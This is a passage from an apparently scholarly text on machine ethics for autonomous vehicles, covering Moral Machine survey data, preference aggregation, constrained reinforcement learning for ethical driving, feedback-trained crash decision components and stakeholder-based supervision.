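In each dilemma, the car's brakes have failed. It kills one group of up to five characters if it stays on course and another group if it swerves. A session had 13 dilemmas, 12 of which tested the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The software also varied whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car did nothing. This let the researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately. For age, the effect is

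$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

averaged over all the other features. It came to 0.49, which means that visitors who had to choose between young and old spared the young about three times in four.

Visitors' strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured women, fit people, people of high status and people who crossed legally. They showed only a slight preference for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

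The strength of these preferences varied between countries. Visitors from a group of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia had a much weaker preference for the young, while those from Latin America and France had a stronger one. In countries with more economic inequality, visitors gave more priority to people of high status. This is a problem for using the answers as weights, because a car that followed them would reproduce a country's existing inequality when choosing whom to protect in a crash.

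The visitors chose to take part, and many were young men. Awad and colleagues tell policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want. They also acknowledge that real cars won't be able to determine with certainty who will die or whether a pedestrian is a child.

### Combining a million voters

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad described the original purpose of the Moral Machine experiment as purely descriptive. But he and two of his co-authors also worked on a proposal to automate decisions with the same data. That proposal, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), used 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to model each visitor's preferences. The system is a last resort, for cases that have no technical solution and that the law does not settle.

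The system describes an outcome $x$ by 23 features, mostly counts of each type of character killed. Each voter $i$ has a list of weights $\beta_i$, and prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ with probability

$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a difference of 1 into about 84%. The researchers find the weights that make each voter's answers most probable, then average them over all $N$ voters. The car picks the outcome with the highest score under the averaged weights:

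$$\bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i, \qquad x^* = \arg\max_x\; \bar\beta \cdot x$$

The researchers do the averaging beforehand, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.

Averaging weights can give a different result from counting votes. In this invented example, the car must kill either two pedestrians or one passenger.

| Voter | Weight per death | Extra weight if a passenger dies | Score if two pedestrians die | Score if the passenger dies | Chance of choosing to sacrifice the passenger |
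|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 84% |
| B | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 69% |
| C | −1 | −4 | −2 | −5 | 0.1% |
| Averaged weights | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | −2.5 | 31% |

Two of the three voters would probably sacrifice the passenger, and the average probability of doing so across all three is 51%. But averaging their weights leads to saving the passenger, because C's weights are so large. C may feel strongly or may just answer very consistently, and the model can't separate the two.

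Such reversals seem to be rare. In tests with two options, the averaged weights produced the same winner as a fuller vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. This shows that the shortcut works, but not that the models match what the voters think. Each voter gave only about 14 answers, which were used to estimate 23 weights.

The resulting weights are also unsuitable for a risk planner. The data contain no probabilities or degrees of injury, so they can't be used to determine how these voters would trade a 5% chance of a death against a 1% chance. How often people prefer something also doesn't measure how much they value it. If everybody had a very slight preference for the young, the young would win every comparison. Discussing a similar study of kidney patients, Noothigattu and colleagues note that choosing the younger patient 90% of the time doesn't make that patient's life nine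 times as valuable.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how minorities fare when a system averages weights. They assumed two groups whose members agree among themselves, and represented each group's weights as an arrow. Under their model, a 30% minority whose arrow is at right angles to the majority's gets the outcome it prefers in about 26% of disputed cases. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, the figure drops to about 13%, so the minority does worse as its disagreement with the majority grows. It still does better than under the most obvious alternative, a majority vote on each case, which would never give it the outcome it prefers in a disputed case.

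Averaging loses this advantage if people answer strategically, because the majority can exaggerate its weights to cancel out the minority's. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the game has an equilibrium in which each group reports one fixed set of weights, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors playing with a website had little reason to exaggerate, but a motoring organisation answering an official survey would have plenty. A system could remove the incentive by picking one person at random and using that person's weights, but then somebody's life might depend on whether the person picked had eccentric views.

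### Do forced choices hide a wish for equality?

The Moral Machine did not give participants the option of treating people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this made the public appear to want cars to discriminate. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Among participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women, but when another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. In a further study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that considers only factors such as the number of people at risk over one that also considers age, gender and status.

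Bigman and Gray also argue that if the website had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their reply to Bigman and Gray, pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the one about equality. Bigman and Gray had already tried a version that mentioned killing, and on half the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower. The reply also presented unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each feature after finishing their dilemmas, with the middle position meaning that both groups should be treated alike. For gender and fitness, the middle was the most common position. Visitors still favoured the young, but they wanted people treated equally regardless of status,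 although their earlier choices had favoured those of high status.

The sliders are weaker evidence than one would expect from their number, because each started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices. Someone who had been forced to favour the young would have started with a slider already set in favour of the young. Still, both teams' results support having cars ignore gender, fitness and status, and differ mainly on age.

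In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) identified a further problem: "treat them equally" doesn't specify what the car should do. They gave 102 participants specific rules that ignore personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Staying on course was the most popular, chosen 76% of the time it was offered. The results for age look very different from the earlier ones.

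| Study | How the survey described ignoring age | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally | 77.3% |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | Decide whom to save and kill without considering personal features | 61.1% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 41.2% |

Support for ignoring age was lower in the surveys that explained what that would involve. The samples differed and the last sample was small, so wording may not explain the whole drop. Support for ignoring gender was about 90% or higher in all three surveys. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the public doesn't want cars to consider gender, but not that it has a settled view about age.

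### Asking about risk

All these surveys told people exactly who would die. Björn Meder and colleagues came closer to real driving in a 2019 study with 1,638 participants. A car could stay in its lane or swerve, and either choice might lead to a collision. Participants knew the probabilities in only some cases, and when they did, their judgments depended heavily on them. But many regarded staying in the lane and braking hard as a reasonable default, even when it didn't minimise the expected harm. Learning that somebody had been hit also changed their judgments of staying less than their judgments of swerving. This fits with Paulo and colleagues' finding that staying on course was popular, and it gives some public support to the braking default from the previous section.

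In a survey that moved further from the trolley problem, Krügel and Matthias Uhl showed a representative sample of Germans ordinary traffic situations in an interactive graphic and asked how an AV should drive. Participants wanted the car to do more than avoid collisions. They were also willing to take some risk themselves, so the social dilemma may be milder when helping others means accepting a slightly higher risk instead of certain death.

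Surveys of this kind are more useful to a planner, because their questions are about the quantities it calculates. The online survey that supplied Geisslinger's weights for total risk, equality and maximin is another example. Nobody has yet surveyed people about everyday risk on a scale close to that of the Moral Machine.

### Language models as respondents

Researchers have also put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models. In a study published in 2024, Kazuhiro Takemoto tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models' choices broadly matched people's preferences for humans over pets and for saving more lives, but tended to be more uncompromising, and a model might almost always choose an option that people only leaned towards. A later study by Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto covered about 50 models. Among openly available ones, larger models' answers were generally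 closer to people's, but newer versions of a model weren't reliably closer than older ones.

Both studies are too old to show how current models would answer. The bigger difficulty is that a close match with public judgments would not show that a model's choices are moral. A model that reproduced the Moral Machine data perfectly would save executives before homeless people, a preference the visitors rejected when they had a slider. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* raises the same difficulty about using dilemmas as benchmarks, since a tester still needs some way to know which choice is moral. Training on raters' feedback, which the next section covers, has the same problem.

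### Whether a majority has moral authority

Noothigattu and colleagues say that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) observes that a credible decision isn't necessarily an ethical one. It also points out that leaving race and ethnicity out of the data is itself an ethical choice. The website's designers made that choice, presumably because they thought some preferences shouldn't count no matter how many people hold them. The philosopher John Harris went further and called the experiment "useless".

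Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, acknowledge that majorities have believed women to be inferior and supported the persecution of heretics. They also accept that people's answers to trolley problems can depend on their mood or on the wording. But they argue that leaving out the public would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Moral theories disagree about who should die, so somebody would have to choose between them. The theories also rest partly on philosophers' intuitions, which wording affects as well.

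They add that a policy's agreement with public opinion counts in its favour in a democracy (a later section covers who has the authority to decide). This middle position is sensible because a widely shared judgment is some evidence that people have noticed something morally important, though this evidence is weaker if there is a good explanation for why so many people would be wrong.

Their proposed method, collective reflective equilibrium, builds on an idea from Rawls. In his version, a person adjusts their judgments about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. The collective version starts with survey data and has two stages:

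1. Policymakers screen the data. They exclude answers that depend on wording, check that respondents understood the question and had time to think, and make sure the sample represents the population. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do.
2. Citizens and experts compare the preferences that remain with the main ethical theories. A preference gains support with each theory that endorses it. If most reasonable theories reject it, policymakers should ignore it however popular it is.

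Gender is an easy case because utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and contractualism all reject it as a reason to save one person over another. Savulescu and colleagues think the number of lives should count because the public, utilitarianism and contractualism all support this. However, not all contractualist approaches do, since Leben's Rawlsian algorithm ignores the number of lives.

### Testing a preference for the young

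The preference for saving the young is a harder case. At the first stage, Savulescu and colleagues accept the Moral Machine data as fairly robust. The preference appeared across demographic groups, and among both visitors who saw only pictures and those who read descriptions. This consistency is a strength, but the screening should also check whether a preference survives a change in the options. Support for ignoring age ranged from 77% to 41% depending on how researchers described it, so the preference for the young arguably fails at this stage. At the least, policymakers would need a better survey before moving to the next stage.

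At the second stage, the theories disagree. A utilitarian would usually save the younger person, who has more life ahead. A Kantian, like Germany's ethics commission, would refuse to rank people by age. A contractualist might favour the young, but perhaps only when the gap is large. In a separate study about two infants who needed intensive care, participants favoured the one expected to live much longer, but tended to toss a coin when the choice was between 40 and 41 years of life. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might likewise save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

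The method gives no rule for handling a popular preference that some theories support and others reject, so it doesn't settle the matter. The compromise would also be hard to build because, as Hölzer notes, current systems can't reliably tell how old someone is. On the present evidence, a rule that sacrifices older people to save younger ones isn't justified. Designers can still act on people's concern for children by having cars slow down near schools and playgrounds, which delays passengers by a few seconds and doesn't sacrifice older pedestrians.

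Public judgments are most useful for deciding how to weigh people, especially for ruling out weights that almost nobody would defend. They could also help decide which human conduct is worth copying, if researchers asked more often about passing distances and less often about brake failure. A voting system always gives an answer, even in rare cases, but it extrapolates from questions in which everyone's fate was certain. "Most people agreed" is also a weak justification to give the people a car harms. The family of an old man harmed by a car could fairly ask for the reasons behind the vote, and collective reflective equilibrium at least requires policymakers to have reasons.

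## Training a driving policy on ethical objectives

The Munich planner calculates everyone's risk while the car is driving, so an engineer can change how the car drives by changing a weight in its formula. A learned driving policy has no such formula, so its developers have to introduce ethical aims during training, through the scores given to its driving. They can set those scores themselves or derive them from people's judgments of what the car did.

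### A penalty or a limit

The simplest method is to subtract an ethical cost, such as the risk to other people, from the reward for good driving. A fixed weight on that cost determines how much risk the policy takes for a given amount of progress. According to a 2025 study of merging by Li, Yuan and colleagues, most studies of learned driving treat safety this way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that even a 100-point penalty for a collision may not prevent one if the expected gain from other rewards is larger.

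Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward and the cost apart. The policy $\pi$ seeks as much reward as possible while its expected cost stays within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward over a drive and $J_C$ is the expected total cost. Many training algorithms turn the limit back into a penalty, but one whose size changes during training. That size is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

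$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

When the cost exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises, so each unit of cost lowers the policy's score more. When the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls. The number $\eta$ scales each adjustment.

Suppose a car keeps meeting slow cyclists. A close pass adds 5 points of reward and 4 points of ethical cost, while following the cyclist adds neither. If the weight on ethical cost is fixed, the car passes every cyclist when the weight is below 1.25 and none when it is above. Suppose the designer instead limits the average cost to 1 point per cyclist and lets the weight $\lambda$ adjust, starting at 1.2 with a step size $\eta$ of 0.1. A close pass is then worth 5 − 4.8 = 0.2 points, so the car passes. The cost is 3 points over the limit, which raises $\lambda$ to 1.5. A pass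 is now worth −1 point, so the car follows, and $\lambda$ drops by 0.1 per round until it returns to 1.2 and the car passes again. The car therefore passes in one round out of four, and the average cost is 1 point, equal to the limit.

The designer in this example decides how much risk is tolerable, and training finds the matching penalty. The public can debate how much risk is tolerable more easily than how many points of progress should offset a point of risk.

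The policy in the example also keeps swinging between two extremes, which is a technical weakness. Real training changes a policy more gradually, but Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel describe the same oscillation and overshoot in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), and these lead the policy to break its limit during training. They damped the swings by making the multiplier respond to how fast the constrained quantity is changing as well as to its accumulated excess over the limit.

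These violations hurt nobody in a simulator, but the final policy still depends on how engineers set up the multiplier. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the OmniSafe software library's documentation, a high starting value or a large step can leave the policy with little reward, while low settings can leave it over the limit. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) also found that results are highly sensitive to the multiplier in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

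### What an average limit allows

The ethical weakness is more serious. A limit on average risk doesn't protect any particular person, because safe encounters can offset dangerous ones. The car in the example stays within its limit yet exposes a quarter of the cyclists to four times the allowed average.

A policy's worst runs can be much less safe than its average run. In *Saute RL* (2022), a simulated car had to reach a goal. With a Lagrangian method designed to limit the worst outcomes, the average safety cost was about 1. At least 90% of runs had no cost, but in the worst 1% the cost was 39 or more. Another method, which also tells the policy how much of its safety budget is left, kept the cost at zero in at least 99% of runs.

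*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) presents a planner for automated driving that uses a separate multiplier for each state. The multiplier is zero where the car is safe, finite at the edge of safety, and in theory infinite where the car can no longer meet the safety constraint. This should stop a policy from making up for a dangerous pass by driving gently for the rest of the trip.

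Someone still has to choose the limit. Li and colleagues calculate it from the user's risk preference, so that the car doesn't merge too timidly or too aggressively for them. But drivers in the other lane share the danger and have no say in the limit, which is also the main objection to the ethical knob.

### EthicAR's two levels

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) applies constrained reinforcement learning to the risks an AV imposes on people. Li and Okhrin posted the paper, which describes their system EthicAR, in August 2025. That November they revised it and gave it a new title, which begins *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* and presents the work as a way to control rare risks in city driving.

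EthicAR has a decision level and an execution level. The decision level is a learned policy with a memory of recent moments. It receives the positions and speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists, as if the car's perception were perfect. It outputs a target speed, a target sideways position, and a time of up to two seconds in which to reach them.

The execution level, which isn't learned, fits a smooth curve from the car's present motion to the target. Two standard controllers then follow the curve, one by adjusting acceleration and the other by steering. Behind the slow cyclist, for example, the decision level might set a target of 5 km/h in the current lane position within two seconds, and the execution level would calculate a gentle slowdown.

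During training, the decision level earns reward for speed, progress and smoothness. It gains 25 points for arriving and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. These penalties are part of the ordinary driving reward, but they already involve value judgments, such as penalizing hitting a pedestrian as heavily as leaving the road.

The separate ethical cost uses the Munich team's harm formula with a different estimate of collision probability. It combines the resulting risks under three of the Munich principles (total risk, equality and maximin) but omits the responsibility principle. A "selfish" version of the cost counts only the AV's own risk.

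Because danger is rare in recorded traffic, this cost is close to zero at most moments, and a policy trained on randomly chosen moments learns little from it. Li and Okhrin therefore use prioritised replay, in which the system stores past moments and trains more often on those where its predictions of reward or cost were most wrong. The system also varies the relative weight of the two kinds of error, with neither counting for more than five times as much as the other.

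### A cost that misses near misses

Li and Okhrin estimate collision probability in two stages. The software first checks whether the AV's outline overlaps the expected outline of the other road user at any moment in the plan. It calculates a probability from the uncertainty in the forecast only if it finds an overlap. This saves computing time, but it means that planned passes 70 centimetres and 1.5 metres from a cyclist both have a collision probability of zero. EthicAR's maximin term doesn't distinguish them either, because it ignores distance. The Munich planner would, because it counts the chance that the cyclist swerves into the AV's path.

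This is an example of reward misspecification, in which the number used for training differs from what the designers wanted. Li and Okhrin want the car to avoid unnecessary closeness to vulnerable people, but this part of the cost penalises only expected contact. Constrained training can't correct the mistake, because it only limits whatever the cost measures. Engineers could fix this mistake quite easily by dropping the first stage or adding a clearance term.

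### What EthicAR's tests found

For the August version, Li and Okhrin trained each agent for 1.5 million steps in simulation, on 1,300 scenes Waymo had recorded in US cities. They tested the agents on 75 other scenes from the same dataset. The table gives average risk scores at the strictest of three cost limits, for agents trained with the ethical cost unless otherwise stated.

| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to the AV |
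|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving reward only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Ethical cost subtracted from the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Cost limit, without memory | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| Cost limit, without prioritised replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| EthicAR with the selfish cost | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The scores are useful only for comparison. If they were real probabilities, EthicAR would have about a 7% chance of seriously injuring somebody.

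Most of the improvement comes from counting risk at all, as it did in the Munich simulations. Subtracting the ethical cost from the reward reduced the risk to others by 60%. Replacing this penalty with a limit gave no further benefit unless the agent also used prioritised replay. Li and Okhrin report only one weighting for the penalty, and a better weight might have narrowed the gap. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence for training harder on rare dangers than for using limits instead of penalties. The scores also vary widely. EthicAR's average of 0.071 has a standard deviation of 0.074.

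At two of the three limits, EthicAR was safer for its own occupants with the ethical cost than with the selfish cost. As the limit tightened, the risk to others under the ethical cost also fell from 0.099 to 0.088 and then to 0.071, whereas under the selfish cost it rose from 0.119 to 0.157 and then fell to 0.099.

In one test scene, the car came up behind a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The agent with the ordinary reward moved sideways and tried to overtake through a very small gap. The agents without memory or without prioritised replay made similar attempts. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist, although its cost function gives cyclists no extra weight. This was the right choice in that traffic, but the scene can't show how long EthicAR would wait if the other lane were clear.

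The November version has stronger evidence. Li and Okhrin used two interactive benchmarks and repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, so the results are less likely to depend on one lucky run. Conflicts were 25–45% less frequent than for comparison agents that completed their tasks equally often, and measures of comfort stayed within 5%. The experiments measured conflicts in a simulator rather than injuries on a road.

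The new title is also more accurate because it drops the earlier claim to "moral reasoning". The policy learns to keep a risk score low and doesn't consider reasons for doing so. EthicAR's limit of 0.6 would be hard to explain to a cyclist because it caps a running total of average risk, inequality and worst possible harm, whereas the Munich limit is a chance of serious injury.

### Two raters and 200 crashes

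*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a component trained with a reward based mostly on people's judgments. The component takes control when braking can't prevent a collision, and chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. It can't choose to brake, although braking would usually make the crash less severe.

They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method best known from training chatbots. A rater sees two trajectories, A and B, and picks the more ethically appropriate one. A reward model then learns to give each trajectory a score $\hat R$ that predicts the rater's choices:

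$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))}}$$

If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that the rater will choose A about 73% of the time. The driving policy then trains on a reward that weights this learned score at 0.7 and basic safety terms at 0.3.

The researchers wrote 200 crash scenarios and kept 40 for testing. A written codebook gave the correct answer for each scenario under two theories. The utilitarian answer was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians, and the Kantian answer was always to stay on course. Two people at a college, who had no training in either theory, gave the feedback.

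The utilitarian agent trained on this feedback gave the codebook's answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). According to Mbrice and colleagues, the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to redirecting harm, even when redirecting it would have meant fewer casualties. The agent learned this preference and chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half the scenarios. When the researchers trained the agent on the simulated environment's reward instead of human feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that human feedback teaches the ethics people live by, which may differ from what philosophers define as ethics.

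The Kantian agent reliably learned the correct answer, but this shows very little because the answer was "stay on course" in all 200 scenarios, and a program that always gave that answer would also get every one right. Mbrice and colleagues accept this and treat the result only as a check that their training software worked.

The rule also represents Kant's ethics poorly. His principle against using people merely as a means doesn't require a car to hit someone when the next lane is empty. The same system includes an optional Kantian penalty, off by default, that applies only to swerves that hit a pedestrian. It would not penalize a swerve into an empty lane, which the codebook marks as wrong.

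### Did the agent learn the raters' ethics?

The utilitarian result is weak evidence that the agent faithfully learned a moral preference. The agent swerved right but never left, even though swerving left was correct in 100 of the 200 scenarios. An aversion to redirecting harm should discourage swerving in either direction, unless the scenarios happened to put the self-sacrificing option mostly on the right. Always swerving left would have been correct in 50% of scenarios, compared with the agent's 42.5%.

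A reward model trained on too little data could produce the same pattern, which Mbrice and colleagues describe as overfitting to noise in the human preferences. With only two raters, nobody can separate a widely shared moral intuition from one person's habits, and the researchers say their finding applies only to this pair.

The recovery to 90.3% is also less surprising than it seems, because without the raters nothing in the reward encouraged self-sacrifice, and the researchers still marked the agent's answers against the codebook. The figure is a peak during training and doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 40 test scenarios, so the two percentages may not be directly comparable. The codebook's utilitarian answer also counts only pedestrians, so an agent could score 100% by driving four passengers into a wall to save one pedestrian. A utilitarian would count the passengers as well,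 and the researchers themselves describe the aim as minimising total casualties.

### Matching the raters or matching the theory

Even so, the experiment illustrates a problem that would remain with a thousand raters. Suppose a city requires AVs to minimise expected deaths, and a company trains its cars on raters who admire self-sacrifice. The cars might match the raters almost perfectly and still break the city's rule by killing two passengers to save one pedestrian. If the company trains on the rule instead, the cars may comply but make choices that most residents reject. The survey found that people approve of self-sacrificing cars but don't want to ride in them, which suggests that even the public's judgments may not give the company a single target.

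An accuracy score therefore means little until the developers say what the policy is supposed to match. Gao, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Alignment Decision Making for Connected Autonomous Vehicle in Traffic Dilemmas*, also trained a driving system on human feedback, and they count its closer match to human preferences as a success. By that standard, Mbrice and colleagues' agent would have done well if it had learned what its raters wanted. But Gao and colleagues also say that vehicles must align with broader moral frameworks, and a closer match with raters can't show that they do.

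Developers could test a policy separately against a stated principle and against the judgments of a large, representative sample of the public. Where the principle and the public disagree, someone has to find out whether people misunderstood the case or the principle left something out. Collective reflective equilibrium, described in the previous section, is one way to do this. Feedback training skips this step because it turns raters' answers into a reward without collecting their reasons.

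### Keeping the goals editable

*Addressing Ethical Challenges in Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2024) argues for keeping ethical goals out of the learned network. It proposes hybrid AI, which combines learned networks with explicit rules and models. The networks process sensor data, recognise objects and predict movements. An explicit layer plans the car's path and contains an "ethical goal function", a formula that defines what counts as harm and how much each harm counts. Developers would be responsible for how well the car perceives and plans, and regulators could oversee the goals.

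Such a function can include more than injuries. Gros and colleagues propose Augmented Utilitarianism, in which outcomes matter, but so do who acts, what they do and how the people affected experience it. For example, a cyclist whom a car passes at 70 centimetres may be unhurt but frightened. A goal function based only on collisions would omit her fear, but one based on Augmented Utilitarianism could include it.

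The main advantage of a planner over a trained policy such as EthicAR is that people can correct its goals more easily. If a city decides that cars should leave cyclists more room, engineers can change one number and check its effect on the planner's choices. With EthicAR, they would have to change the cost function, retrain the policy and test whether it had learned the change without getting worse at something else.

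Gros and colleagues acknowledge that explicit systems also have weaknesses. Experts have to write and maintain the rules, which is slow and expensive, and the number of possible combinations can grow too large to reason through. But explicit planners can work on a moderate scale. Gros and colleagues cite one by van der Ploeg and colleagues that uses a structured map of traffic knowledge to judge risk and ran in real time in 309 variations of four simulated traffic situations.

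Their criticism of purely learned driving is less convincing in places. Their main example, Wayve's GAIA-1, is a model that generates driving video, not the software that drives Wayve's cars. Much of the difficulty they describe would also remain in a hybrid system, because its perception is still learned. They warn that a network trained mostly on images of white people may be worse at detecting people with darker skin. If so, a hybrid system would protect those pedestrians less, even if its goal function gave every detected pedestrian equal weight.

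A smaller step is to keep the learned policy and add a shield, a separate program that blocks or alters unsafe actions before the car carries them out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a problem that can arise when training with a shield. Suppose the policy proposes a close pass of a cyclist and the shield makes the car stay behind instead. If the training software records the safe outcome under "close pass", the policy learns that close passes are harmless. Engineers therefore have to train on the action the car took. A shield can guarantee a minimum gap if the sensors have measured the gap correctly, but it is less suited to weighing a cyclist's safety against a passenger's delay, because it is designed to reject actions, not to rank the ones that remain.

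Ethical training objectives require developers to state how much each person's risk counts, though a limit on average risk can still hide who bears it. The policy also doesn't have to copy human driving, unless raters reintroduce human habits through their feedback. Prioritised replay gives the policy more practice with rare dangers, but only the kinds that occur in its training scenes. Justifying a particular manoeuvre is the hardest part. A company could show a cyclist its cost formula and its limit, but she would still not know why the network passed her so closely. With an explicit goal function, the company could show her how the car scored each option, and she could challenge a specific number.

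## Designing for stakeholders' reasons and expectations

In value-sensitive design, an engineering approach from the 1990s, designers consult the people a product will affect, as well as those who buy or build it, while they are still deciding what it should do. An AV developer would therefore consult cyclists before deciding what the car's goal function should count, rather than leave them to challenge its numbers afterwards. The developer would then have to turn each person's concerns into something the software can check, and decide what the car should do when those concerns conflict.

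### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a machine might kill someone without anyone being responsible. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it, which researchers at Delft University of Technology and elsewhere have since applied to cars. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the people it affects. The tracing condition requires responsibility for that behaviour to lead back to people who, as Suryana and colleagues put it, are appropriately informed and accountable.

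Neither condition requires a person at the wheel. A driverless car can track a cyclist's reasons if it leaves more room when she wobbles. To check tracing, an investigator would look for whoever approved the car's passing distance and find out whether that person understood its effects.

An incident in September 2025 shows why tracing can be difficult. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reports that police in San Bruno, California, pulled over an empty Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. An operator apologised through a speaker and promised that the company would look into it. At the time, California police couldn't ticket a car without a driver. The operator was answerable only as the person speaking to the officers, who had no way to find out who had approved the software.

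### A supervisor that checks the car's behaviour

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, tried to build the tracking condition into a working control system. It runs in four steps:

1. A planner searches for a path, adding up costs for length, roughness, closeness to obstacles and breaking traffic rules. At first, the cost of breaking a rule is so high that the planner treats forbidden areas much like obstacles.
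2. A controller drives the car along the path and slows it if a collision threatens.
3. A supervisor continually scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 from the standpoint of each stakeholder.
4. If any score falls below 0.7, the supervisor triggers a new plan. The planner can then temporarily lower the cost of forbidden areas and look for a path through them.

The test case resembles the one in the first section, with a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road and a policymaker, a driver and the cyclist as the stakeholders. With the constants the researchers chose, the scores are

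$$R_{policy}=e^{-0.2x},\qquad R_{driver}=e^{-0.2(t_d-10)},\qquad R_{cyclist}=e^{-0.2(8-d)}\cdot e^{-0.2(t_c-5)}$$

Here $x$ is how many metres the car is over the centre line and $d$ is its distance from the cyclist in metres. The car has spent $t_d$ seconds within 12 metres of her and $t_c$ seconds within 8 metres. Each factor stays at 1 until the car passes the relevant limit, and the factors for waiting and following return to 1 once the car is far enough away. (The published formula for the cyclist's safety has a reversed sign, which would raise her score as the car came closer. The version here follows the researchers' companion study.)

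Without the supervisor, the simulated car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The driver's score fell almost to zero. With the supervisor, the car followed for about 11 seconds until the driver's score dropped below 0.7. It then crossed into the other lane, passed the cyclist, and finished in 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dipped during the pass and recovered afterwards.

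The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but the formulas have some odd consequences. The driver's score reaches 0.7 after about 11.8 seconds of close following, while the cyclist's reaches 0.7 when the car is 6.2 metres away, even if it has only just arrived. No car can pass her at that distance on a road seven metres wide, so every pass crosses her threshold. Her safety score also barely differs between a dangerous pass with a 70-centimetre gap (0.23) and a considerate one with a 1.5-metre gap (0.27).

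The policymaker is much easier to satisfy, because the policymaker's score stays above 0.7 until the car is nearly 1.8 metres over the line. If the distance is measured from the middle of the car and the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the car could drive down the centre of the oncoming lane without triggering a new plan. The car could also satisfy all three stakeholders by following the cyclist at 13 metres for an hour, because the driver's score depends on close following, not lateness.

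Engineers could fix these faults, and Suryana and colleagues say the constants are adjustable and should come from studies of real people. A harder problem is that applying one threshold to everyone means weighing their complaints against each other. With these constants, a passenger who has waited 11.8 seconds has as strong a claim to a new plan as a cyclist with a car 6.2 metres away, and nothing in the tracking condition justifies treating those claims as equal.

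The remedy also favours one side, because lowering the penalty for entering forbidden areas helps an impatient passenger but would be the wrong response to a policymaker's complaint. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger doesn't resolve conflicts between values, and they leave the choice among new plans to future work. As with the value-aligned domains described earlier, the software can detect a conflict, but something else has to make the decision.

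### Scoring the alternatives

The same group's companion method, which produced the ranking of four manoeuvres in the first section, takes up that choice. With one reason per stakeholder, the score of a trajectory $T$ is

$$S(T)=B(w)\sum_i w_i F_i(T)$$

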